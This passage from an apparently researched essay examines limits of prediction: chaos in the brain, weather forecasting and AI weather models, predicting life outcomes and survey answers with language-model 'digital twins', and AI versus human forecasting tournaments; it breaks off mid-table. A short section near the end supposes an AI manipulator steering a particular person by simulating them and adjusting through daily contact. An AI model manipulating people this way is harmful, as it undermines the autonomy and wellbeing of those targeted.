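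Human behaviour is more predictable than that, and AI Impacts gives three reasons. The parts of the brain that control a given behaviour may not be chaotic at the time. The chaos may have stable statistics, so a person's average behaviour is predictable even though the exact firing of their neurons is not. People can also imagine themselves in someone else's place, using their own brain as a rough model of the other person's. AI Impacts suggests that such rules of thumb may beat a detailed simulation over longer periods, much as climate averages beat a weather model for a distant date.

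Chaos in neurons doesn't establish that choices are unpredictable. Someone deciding whether to accept a job may go through millions of chaotic neural events and reach the same answer however those events turn out. Microscopic uncertainty can change the decision only if it grows at every step from molecules to cells, cells to networks, and networks to behaviour. If the fluctuations average out at any step, a predictor can ignore everything below that scale.

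Nobody knows whether such a scale exists. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of behaviour inherently unpredictable, and plausible that some human abilities require magnified atomic uncertainty. AI Impacts argues that evolution would probably have removed chaos from the brain if it were useless. This argument is suggestive at best, because chaos might be a harmless side effect of circuits that respond quickly, and natural selection doesn't remove those. AI Impacts also reports that practically all neuroscientists expect a model without quantum mechanics to capture everything in the brain that matters for behaviour.

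### Whether an outside mind could know the odds

Even if nobody can predict a particular choice, a predictor might still know its exact probability. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers whether this too could be impossible. He imagines a machine that scans a person's brain without harming it and then forecasts their choices, or at least gives accurate odds for them. Ordinary quantum chance wouldn't stop the machine from giving accurate odds. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the odds so well that nobody would call the atom's behaviour free.

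Aaronson looks for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can express as a probability. The argument begins with the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, under which no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If a person's choices depended on the exact quantum state of something in the brain, a scanner would either miss the relevant details or disturb them. Aaronson speculates that some of these states, called "freebits", date back to the early universe and that nobody has ever measured them. Nobody could calculate odds for a freebit from physical law, so if chaos in the brain magnified one into a decision, a machine trying to predict the decision would have no odds for it either.

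Aaronson presents this only as a possibility. It would be refuted if neuroscientists found a scale in the brain at which the fluctuations average out, or if somebody built the machine. It also requires suitable freebits, and the obvious candidates are doubtful. Light left over from the early universe reaches us constantly, but physicists already have accurate probabilities for its behaviour. Aaronson acknowledges that the same reasoning could apply to the weather, which few people would call free, so this kind of unpredictability can't be enough for free will.

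Such uncertainty might matter little to a predictor in practice. Someone who chooses tea on 80% of mornings may do so for reasons that no scan could uncover, but an observer can still estimate the rate from past mornings. If the estimate is 75%, the error adds only about 0.01 bits to the average log loss. The uncertainty would matter much more for a choice that a person makes only once, because there would be no record of similar choices.

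## How close weather forecasts are to the limit

Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, unlike someone predicting a choice that a person makes only once. They have recorded how accurate their forecasts are for decades and have a theory of how their errors grow. This makes weather the best-measured case of how close predictors have come to a physical limit.

Forecasters usually score a global forecast on the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This height is roughly five and a half kilometres, and a map of it shows the large areas of high and low pressure. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual departures of the height from its normal value for the time of year. A perfect forecast scores 1, a useless one scores about 0, and forecasters conventionally call a forecast skilful if it scores at least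 0.6.

In 2019, Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) met this standard up to about 10 days ahead. Thirty years earlier, the figure was 7 days. Hurricane track forecasts improved faster. By 2016, the average five-day error for Atlantic storms was smaller than the two-day error had been in 1990.

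### Why smaller errors buy less and less time

In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave the main reason to think this improvement must end. He proposed that some deterministic systems have a range of prediction that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error", which is the stricter kind of limit described earlier for turbulent fluids.

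Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that errors in the position and strength of a large low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies below the clouds double faster still. Errors also spread from smaller motions of the air to larger ones, so a forecaster who maps every large system perfectly but misses the eddies will soon predict the wrong clouds, which then push the predicted large systems off course.

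Palmer illustrates this with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model represent smaller motions, but if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the forecast gains only half as much time, or 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. The table compares this with a system in which every halving adds 3.5 days:

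| Times the boxes are halved | Range if every halving adds 3.5 days | Range in Palmer's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 10.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 2 | 14 days | 12.3 days |
| 3 | 17.5 days | 13.1 days |
| 10 | 42 days | 13.99 days |
| Without end | No limit | 14 days |

The 14-day limit depends on the numbers Palmer chose. If each gain were 63% of the one before, as the standard theory of turbulence implies, the gains would add up to about 19 days. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't reliably show where that limit is. Lorenz's calculation gave limits of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

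This is what Lorenz meant by the butterfly effect. The name comes from a 1972 talk whose title asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Many people now use the term for chaos in general.

The limit exists only if small motions carry enough energy. Physicists describe the size of a motion by its wavenumber k, which is larger for smaller motions. Suppose that the energy at each wavenumber is proportional to k⁻ᵖ. According to ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), the time an error needs to spread to motions twice as wide is then proportional to:

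k^((p − 3)/2)

If p is less than 3, this time shrinks as the motions get smaller, and the total stays finite. If p equals 3, every doubling in size takes equally long, so finer measurements would keep extending the forecast. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) cites aircraft measurements in which p is about 3 for motions wider than roughly 500 to 1,000 kilometres and about 5/3 for smaller ones. A finite limit would therefore have to come from the smaller motions. Lorenz had emphasised results that used 5/3 for large weather systems too, which is part of the main objection to the 1969 model.

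Experiments on real turbulence are difficult because nobody can start the same flow twice. Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026), in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, instead searched 1,000 seconds of wind-tunnel measurements for moments when the last few readings nearly matched, then measured how fast the later readings diverged. The difference grew exponentially at first, then more slowly, in the way theory predicts for errors that no longer depend on their starting size, and finally levelled off. The closest matches diverged fastest, as Lorenz had expected. The experiment supports the theory, but the readings came from a single probe. Two moments that match there may differ greatly a few centimetres away, so the experiment can't show how long a forecast of the whole flow could last.

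### Where the two-week limit came from

The familiar two-week limit is older than Lorenz's argument. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported tests in which early computer models of the global atmosphere ran twice from almost the same starting state. They estimated that errors double about every five days, and *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* traces the two-week limit to this estimate. At that rate, an error grows only about sevenfold in two weeks. In a memoir, UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a modeller recalls showing Charney a test in which the error reached its maximum after about three weeks. These early models had very coarse grids, so they left out the small motions whose errors grow fastest.

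Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of test with ECMWF's operational model, whose boxes were about 9 kilometres wide. For each of six dates, they made ten forecasts whose starting states differed by about as much as the real uncertainty in the measurements, then ten more with differences a tenth as large. Forecasts in the first group differed as much as unrelated weather maps after 10 to 12 days, and those in the second after 14 or 15. A formula fitted to the results implied that even much smaller starting errors would extend the forecasts by only hours or perhaps minutes, so Zhang and colleagues put the limit for the middle latitudes at about 15 days.

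Their numbers also show diminishing returns from reducing the starting error. Halving today's error would extend the forecast range by about two days. A tenfold reduction added three to five days in the simulations, compared with the nearly seven it would add if every halving added two.

The limit is much shorter for small weather features:

| Width of the feature | Limit on the forecast |
|---|---|
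| Less than 200 km | Less than 3 days |
| Less than 400 km | Less than 5 days |
| Less than 1,000 km | Less than 10 days |
| Large weather systems | About 15 days |

Other estimates are somewhat longer. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite simulations that were fine enough to represent thunderstorms and whose errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. They also cite a limit of about 23 days for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. Averaging the forecasts removes the details that differ between them and keeps the broad pattern.

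An ensemble is also useful because it gives probabilities. Palmer describes how aid agencies used to wait until a disaster had happened before sending food and medicine. Now they send them when the forecast probability of a disaster passes a threshold they chose in advance.

### How AI models forecast the weather

Most physics-based models calculate the motion of the air from equations. Developers usually train an AI weather model, which is a neural network, on about 40 years of past weather to predict a map of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours after the one it is given. The network makes a longer forecast by running again on its own output. The training maps come from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model.

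*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have beaten the best physics-based forecasts up to 10 days ahead on the usual measures, and that they run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast. ECMWF put its own AI model into operation in February 2025. Some AI models have done worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which by definition are missing from their training data. But *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that AI models that give probabilities now do better than physics-based ones on record-breaking heat.

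These models are faster and more accurate, but their forecasts still stop being useful before the expected limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather on weather from 2020 and 2021. Its forecasts stayed above the 0.6 standard for 9.3 days.

Garg and colleagues ran ten AI models of very different designs from the same starting states and found that the models shared about 60% of their error by the fifth day. This could mean their forecasts are close to the best anyone could make from those states. But the models learned from similar data, so they may share mistakes that a better model would avoid.

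### Starting states that give a month of skill

Vonich and Hakim think that large weather patterns may be predictable for much longer than 15 days. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and looked for the starting state that would have given the best forecast. Their method has four steps:

1. Make a two-day forecast from the reanalysis and compare it with the weather that followed.
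2. Work backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each starting value would have changed the error.
3. Adjust all the starting values slightly to reduce the error, and repeat up to 100 times.
4. Lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the improved starting state.

They did this for 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. Fitting the first 14 days reduced the average squared error on day ten by 86%, with reductions for individual forecasts ranging from 77% to 91%. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days. These forecasts stayed above the 0.6 standard for 27.5 days and kept statistically detectable skill for 33 days. A smaller test with a different reanalysis gave similar improvements.

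The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. On average, they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Balloon measurements suggest that the reanalysis makes part of this circulation too weak, so some of the adjustments probably corrected real errors. But applying only the average adjustment reduced the forecast error by 1–2%, so nearly all the benefit came from changes specific to each date.

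Some of those changes made up for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell most on day four, by 21%. GraphCast's error had fallen by 62% on the same day. The comparison is a little unfair to the method because Pangu-Weather could not use all the corrections. It takes one starting map instead of two and doesn't use vertical motion or rainfall.

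No forecaster could have made these adjustments at the time, because they depend on the later weather. Almost all of the 33 days of skill fall within the 32 days of weather that the method had already used. In the larger test, after the fitting stopped at day 14, the error grew much as it does early in an ordinary forecast, and the advantage was gone by about day 30. Vonich and Hakim accept that they have shown only that such starting states exist, and that nobody yet knows how to find them in real time.

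They nevertheless conclude from the result that small errors may have only a weak effect on large patterns in the atmosphere. Their version of GraphCast has a grid of about 100 kilometres, so it doesn't represent individual thunderstorms. If errors from small motions always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting state should make a forecast skilful for a month.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the existence of good starting states, because someone with hindsight can choose a state that compensates for later disturbances. In the earlier example, a system's errors double at every step. If chance also pushes that system by up to 0.001 at each step, a forecaster who knows the exact starting value but not the pushes could be wrong by more than 0.1 after seven steps. Someone who learns the pushes afterwards can shift the starting value by half the first push, a quarter of the second,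 an eighth of the third, and so on. A model without pushes will then stay within 0.001 of the real system at every step. Such a starting value exists even if the pushes are objective chance and no mind could have predicted them.

Offsetting a later disturbance requires a finer change to the starting state, and Vonich and Hakim also needed more precise arithmetic to fit longer periods. Their result suggests that small motions disturb the large patterns only modestly at each step, since no starting state could make up for very large disturbances. But modest disturbances can still grow enough to ruin a real forecast.

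### Why AI models lack the butterfly effect

Errors also grow differently in GraphCast than they do in the atmosphere as physicists understand it. Palmer describes a 2023 test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig reduced the starting error to a thousandth of its usual size. The tiny errors grew very quickly at first in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim saw no such rapid growth in GraphCast either. Chen and colleagues found that four newer models that produce ensembles also reproduce the fast early growth poorly, though they tested only one starting date.

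Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere similar to the one Boffetta and colleagues used. In their test, 8 slow variables represented the large patterns and 256 fast ones represented the small motions. They trained networks of identical design, some on only the slow variables and others on all of them, at time steps of different lengths.

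The network with the least detail had no butterfly effect. In the network with the most detail, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as in the original equations. But its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

More complete data can make a forecast worse. A perfect network would not have this problem, but real networks make small mistakes at every step, and when a network represents the fast motions, those mistakes grow quickly and spread to the large patterns. A network with only coarse data can learn how storms usually affect the large patterns without having to place each storm correctly. In Lorenz 96, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in such a network than in the true system.

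Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with different time steps. As the time step fell from 24 hours to 1 hour, the range of skilful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0, while the growth of tiny errors became more like that in physics-based models. This result is less clear than the one from Lorenz 96. The one-hour network has to run 24 times as often as the 24-hour one, so its own mistakes have more chances to accumulate. It also produces too much variation at the smallest scales, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it has the real butterfly effect.

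They also trained networks to work backwards from today's weather to earlier days. A network trained on the reanalysis kept its skill for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This should be almost impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences over time, and reversing them magnifies every small error. Physics-based calculations that attempt it quickly break down. In Lorenz 96, the networks lost this ability when the training data included the fast motions, which is further evidence that they learn a smoother system than the real one.

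### Whether such a model can measure the atmosphere's limit

A model without the butterfly effect can't show by itself how far ahead the atmosphere is predictable. In GraphCast, small errors eventually double about once a day, however small they were at the start. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error therefore adds a little over three days of predictability in the model, and a millionfold reduction adds about 20. Further reductions would keep adding days, up to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. But the results of Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that this steady error growth comes from the coarse training data, so it doesn't measure the atmosphere's predictability.

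Vonich and Hakim partly avoid this problem by comparing their forecasts with real weather, but they had already used that weather to choose the starting states. A stronger test would choose the states using only observations from before the forecast began. If such forecasts regularly kept their skill for 20 days in the middle latitudes, the 15-day estimate would be wrong.

The physics-based estimates aren't certain either, because they depend on how well the models represent storms. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a physics-based one. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that errors in the large patterns dominated from the start. They suggest that these errors, rather than ones spreading up from the smallest scales, may often limit forecasts.

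This is compatible with Lorenz's argument. Palmer points out that today's observations leave the smallest motions almost completely unknown, so errors there are already about as large as they can be. Errors in the large patterns start small and can grow much more. The butterfly effect would become important only if measurements were much better, so a model without it can still make excellent forecasts today. Vonich and Hakim may therefore be right that better large-scale starting states would improve forecasts a great deal, even if small motions eventually impose a limit.

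AI has still disproved an older expectation about how much past data weather forecasting would need. In another 1969 study, Lorenz searched past records for pairs of similar weather maps to see how fast they diverged, but found too few good matches. A 1994 estimate put the records needed to forecast by finding such matches at about 10³⁰ years. AI models use about 40 years of records. They don't need to find an earlier day when the whole globe looked the same, because they learn general rules for how patterns change and can apply what happened in one region to another. They also predict only the coarser features of the weather. The 1994 estimate applied to forecasting by matching whole weather maps, so AI could forecast with far shorter records without breaking any physical law.

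If Zhang and colleagues are right, the best forecasts of large weather systems already cover about two-thirds of the possible range. At the past rate of about one day per decade, gaining the remaining five days would take half a century. A superintelligence might gain them much sooner by building better models and extracting more from existing satellite data, but it would still need to know the starting state about ten times as accurately, which may require new instruments. Even then, it could not predict a week ahead where a thunderstorm would form.

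## How far individual lives can be predicted

Researchers test how far individual lives can be predicted by giving many people the same data and seeing how closely the best predictions match what happened next. They can't find the limit by watching errors grow in a simulation, because nobody has equations for a human life like the ones forecasters use for the atmosphere.

The best-known attempt to predict individual lives was the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020). The 160 teams used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. They received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The data came from interviews with parents, teachers and the children, and from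 tests and home visits. The teams also saw outcomes for half the families when the child was 15, and had to predict six outcomes for the rest: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the household had experienced hardship, eviction, job loss or job training.

The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

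R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that gives every family the average. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even with an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from always predicting the average.

The winning entries, many of which used complex machine learning, did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Three of these described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was an earlier measurement of the outcome or of something closely related. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and all the teams had trouble predicting the same families. Cleverer methods would therefore probably not have helped much with the same data at the time.

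A forecast with a low R² can still be useful, especially for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that the scores are hard to compare because 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, while 21% had a caregiver who had lost a job. Suppose half of all families have a 2% risk of eviction and the other half a 10% risk. A forecaster who knew every family's exact risk would have an R² of only 0.03, but could still tell a housing charity which families were five times as likely to be evicted.

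### What newer tests changed

Six outcomes cover only a small part of a life. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

Some outcomes were much more predictable. The R² was 0.63 for whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But complex modelling added little to these results. The child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33 for height, and adding height at age nine raised it to 0.62, as high as the best of the thousands of models. Across all outcomes, the median gain in R² over a single-variable model was 0.01.

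The models may not have extracted everything the data contained. In 31% of cases the chosen model did worse than the one-variable model, even though that model was among the candidates. With results for only about 2,000 families, Cantrell and colleagues couldn't reliably tell which model was best. They have so far analysed half their sample and did not test newer AI models designed for tables of data.

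*Births are difficult to predict* (2026), by Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, reports on a competition to predict births in the Netherlands, which tested whether far more data would help. The 147 researchers who took part used information from 2020 or earlier to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Others used government registers covering all of the nearly six million residents aged 18 to 45, with details of their work, income, homes and families.

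The main score, F1, combines the share of actual parents a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect model scores 1.

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | About 4 million | 987 |
| F1 using basic facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 using only people's stated plans to have children | Not recorded | 0.64 |
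| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The best survey model identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of its positive predictions were right. The best register model identified 64%, but only 55% of its positive predictions were right. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to achieve. After Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63, still no worse than the register model's. The gap between the best models and the basic-facts models is probably exaggerated, because several teams tuned their cut-off for predicting a birth to maximise F1, while the basic-facts models used a fixed 50%.

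Changing the type of model made little difference. A language model and a network trained on sequences of life events both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below an older method based on decision trees. Training the best register model on as few people as the survey had would have lowered its score from 0.59 to 0.50, but adding people beyond about 100,000 improved it little. New information helped more. A single question about people's plans was more useful for prediction than decades of official records, and adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available.

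### Why the predictions fail

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the error into two parts:

expected squared error = variation among people with identical data + squared error in estimating their average

The best prediction for children with identical records is their average grade, so the first part is irreducible error. The second part is reducible error, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error.

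To find out what the records had missed, they interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the Challenge's best model predicted. They found three kinds of missing information. Some of it didn't exist when the children were nine. A girl they call Bella had a stable childhood until her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy they call Charles attended an online school and spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a four-point scale, while the model had predicted 3.15.

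Other facts existed, but the survey had not asked about them. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better school. The survey also recorded some facts too coarsely. At nine, Hennessey had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. That answer covered both a distant relationship and one in which, as she later told the interviewers, they fought physically and her mother sometimes called the police.

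These stories are plausible, but they don't prove that the missing facts would have made the predictions accurate. The families already knew the outcomes when they explained them, and other children lose a parent without their grades falling. To learn how much a father's death changes the forecast, a researcher would have to compare many children whose fathers had died, including those who did well.

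Collecting more facts about each person can also make it harder to learn from the data. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived, so almost nobody would have an exact match to learn from. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities. New variables can reduce the irreducible error but increase the reducible error, unless the number of people in the data also grows or somebody already knows which variables matter.

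### Whether poor scores show that lives are unpredictable

Yan and Rahal object that the irreducible error in such studies depends on what the survey measured, and they suggest that "life trajectories may be trivial to predict in the future". *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) uses a new source of information, essays that British people born in 1958 wrote as children. Language models that analysed these essays predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. However, ability and education are fairly stable traits, and the result doesn't show that essays could predict events such as an eviction.

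Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They argue that the Challenge would show that lives are inherently unpredictable only if the best models were close to the best possible ones for the data, and the low scores were not due to missing variables or a poor choice of outcome. They think that the 160 varied entries partly support the first condition, but that a few thousand families are too few for so many variables. The interviews give reason to doubt the second. Freiesleben and Zezulka also point out that the study covers unusually disadvantaged families and a volatile age. In another study, the hourly wages of people in their forties could be predicted with an R² of 0.53.

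The objection is right that low scores can't prove that the outcomes depend on chance rather than missing data. But it would apply to any failed forecast, including one of a fair coin, so it gives no reason to expect that better data would succeed. Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish missing data from chance.

Adding people to the training data tests for reducible error. In the Dutch registers, scores levelled off as people were added, which suggests that the best model was already learning most of what a model of its type could learn from those variables. Adding variables tests for missing information, and the question about plans showed that the registers lacked something important. Measuring again closer to the outcome would test whether the decisive facts existed earlier. If a child's grades at 15 became predictable only from facts collected at 14, a bigger survey at nine might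 not have helped. This test wouldn't be conclusive, because an early sign of the later facts might have gone unmeasured.

The strongest evidence comes from childbearing, where the odds of the random events are already known. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which having a child depended only on age, having a partner, wanting a child, and chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. A model given the first three facts scored an F1 of 0.94 for the survey population if 1% of births came from failed contraception, and 0.86 if 17% did. The best model on real data scored 0.76, so these kinds of chance explain only part of its error.

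Chance limits predictions about having a child more for some couples than for others. A couple who want a child within three years must conceive in about the first 27 months. Ignoring lost pregnancies, a couple with a 20% chance of conceiving each month will almost certainly succeed, while a couple with a 5% chance will succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁷). The best forecast for couples with a 5% chance is that they will have a child in time, but this will be wrong for about one in four of them.

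This ceiling also depends on what information the predictor has. A fertility test might reveal which couples have the lower chance of conceiving, and Sivak and colleagues accept that better biological data could in principle reduce some of the variation they treated as random. But their simulated people never changed their minds, separated or lost a job, so the real ceiling for someone with only the survey could be lower.

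If nothing measurable when Bella was nine could have predicted a death, that death adds irreducible error to any forecast made then, whether or not it was objectively random. Yan and Rahal accept that more distant outcomes are harder to predict. Existing studies can't establish how many unforeseen events left signs that someone could have measured.

### People's own consistency as a benchmark

Predicting what someone will say in a survey is easier than predicting what will happen to them. People often answer the same question differently two weeks later, so some researchers compare a model's accuracy with how accurately people reproduce their own answers.

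*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known work of this kind. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. In the original result, as summarised in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

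Park and colleagues have since revised the paper using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added survey answers to the interviews. The last column below divides each score on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, by people's own consistency:

| Method | Answers that match the person's | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
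| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%, so a figure like 85% is less impressive than it sounds. From that baseline, the simulation that uses interviews and surveys gets about two-thirds of the way to matching how consistently people repeat their own answers, which is still a large gain from a few hours of questions.

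A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, depending on their mood. Two of their answers will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. If all the survey questions had two options and each person's two answers were independent apart from their usual leanings, a consistency of 79.5% would put the highest possible accuracy between 79.5% and 88%. It would be 79.5% if people had firm views on some questions and answered the others at random, and 88% if they were equally steady on all of them. People who remember their earlier answers will seem more consistent than they are.

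Other researchers have tested whether such simulations, often called digital twins, capture the individual or only the type of person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a public dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Twins built from it predicted people's answers about 88% as accurately as the people's own repeated answers did. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for a model given only 14 demographic facts and 73.4% for one given no information about the person. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20.

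The accuracy is high because a model can get close to most people's answers by predicting a typical answer for everyone. The correlation measures how well the model predicts who will answer higher or lower than others, and a correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation in answers.

The revised results of Park and colleagues are more favourable. Their simulation from interviews and surveys agreed with the real person's answers 73% of the time and with a generic simulation's answers 64% of the time, so it captured something individual. The newer model and the questions may each explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped heavily with the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues used new situations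 that the earlier answers were less likely to cover.

What people do seems harder to simulate than what they think. In games played for real money, Park and colleagues' simulations predicted choices no better than the average choice did, and the interviews didn't help. Players matched their own earlier choices noticeably better than the simulations did, so chance in their behaviour doesn't fully explain the failure. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cautions that predicting withheld answers doesn't show how far a twin can replace new measurements of the person.

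### Foreseeing and steering a particular person

An AI that had interviewed someone for two hours could make good guesses about their opinions, but nobody has shown that it could foresee the course of their life. The existing tests don't rule this out for a more capable system with access to years of messages, medical records and location data. But even that system would have to predict the illnesses, job losses and decisions of everyone close to the person, as well as any effect that chaos in the brain has on the person's own choices, so its forecasts would probably be much less accurate several years ahead.

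Steering someone requires a different kind of knowledge, namely how they would respond to a particular action. Simulations are still unreliable at predicting this. When Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments, their best simulation overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. It got their relative sizes about right, with a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments are too few to show how well this would hold elsewhere. A manipulator who relied on such a simulation might choose a good message but greatly overestimate its effect on a given person.

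A manipulator in regular contact with someone could correct such mistakes. Charles's mother had not predicted that he would play video games in the basement, but when she saw his grades, she told him "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered. An AI that talked to someone every day could also notice changes and respond to them, whether to help or harm the person, so the low scores in these studies do little to show that people are safe from it. They are better evidence that an AI could not plan a person's life years ahead from a file and have the plan work without adjustment.

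## Whether AI forecasts of world events are nearing a ceiling

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems predict events such as elections, wars and company results. Each event happens only once, but organizers can compare everyone's answers to hundreds of questions a year. This makes tournaments a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at such forecasts. In 2025 the best AI systems were still clearly worse than the best people, but by the summer of 2026 they had caught up. Both may be close to a limit set by chance, or AI may keep improving and overtake people.

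### Why scores rank forecasters but don't reveal the ceiling

A common score for yes-or-no questions is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (This is half the Brier score that the Good Judgment Project used.) If the event's true probability is q and the forecaster says f, the expected score is:

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

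The first term is the reducible error, and the second is the irreducible error. But a real event happens only once, so nobody can observe q. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on each of 100 questions, and 70 of the events happen. Perhaps every event had a 70% chance, and no better forecast was possible. Or perhaps someone who knew the right facts could have seen that 70 of the events were certain and the other 30 impossible. The forecaster's average score is 0.21 in both cases.

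Comparing two forecasters on the same questions avoids part of this problem, because the irreducible term is the same for both and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that a raw success rate depends on how hard the questions are, so we can only judge forecasters against each other. The comparison shows which forecaster is closer to the ceiling, but not how far the better one is from it.

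### How AI systems drew level

The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems, or bots. In the spring 2026 round, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is:

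100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are the ones the teams gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series so far. The last column below converts each average into the typical difference in probability:

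| Round | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
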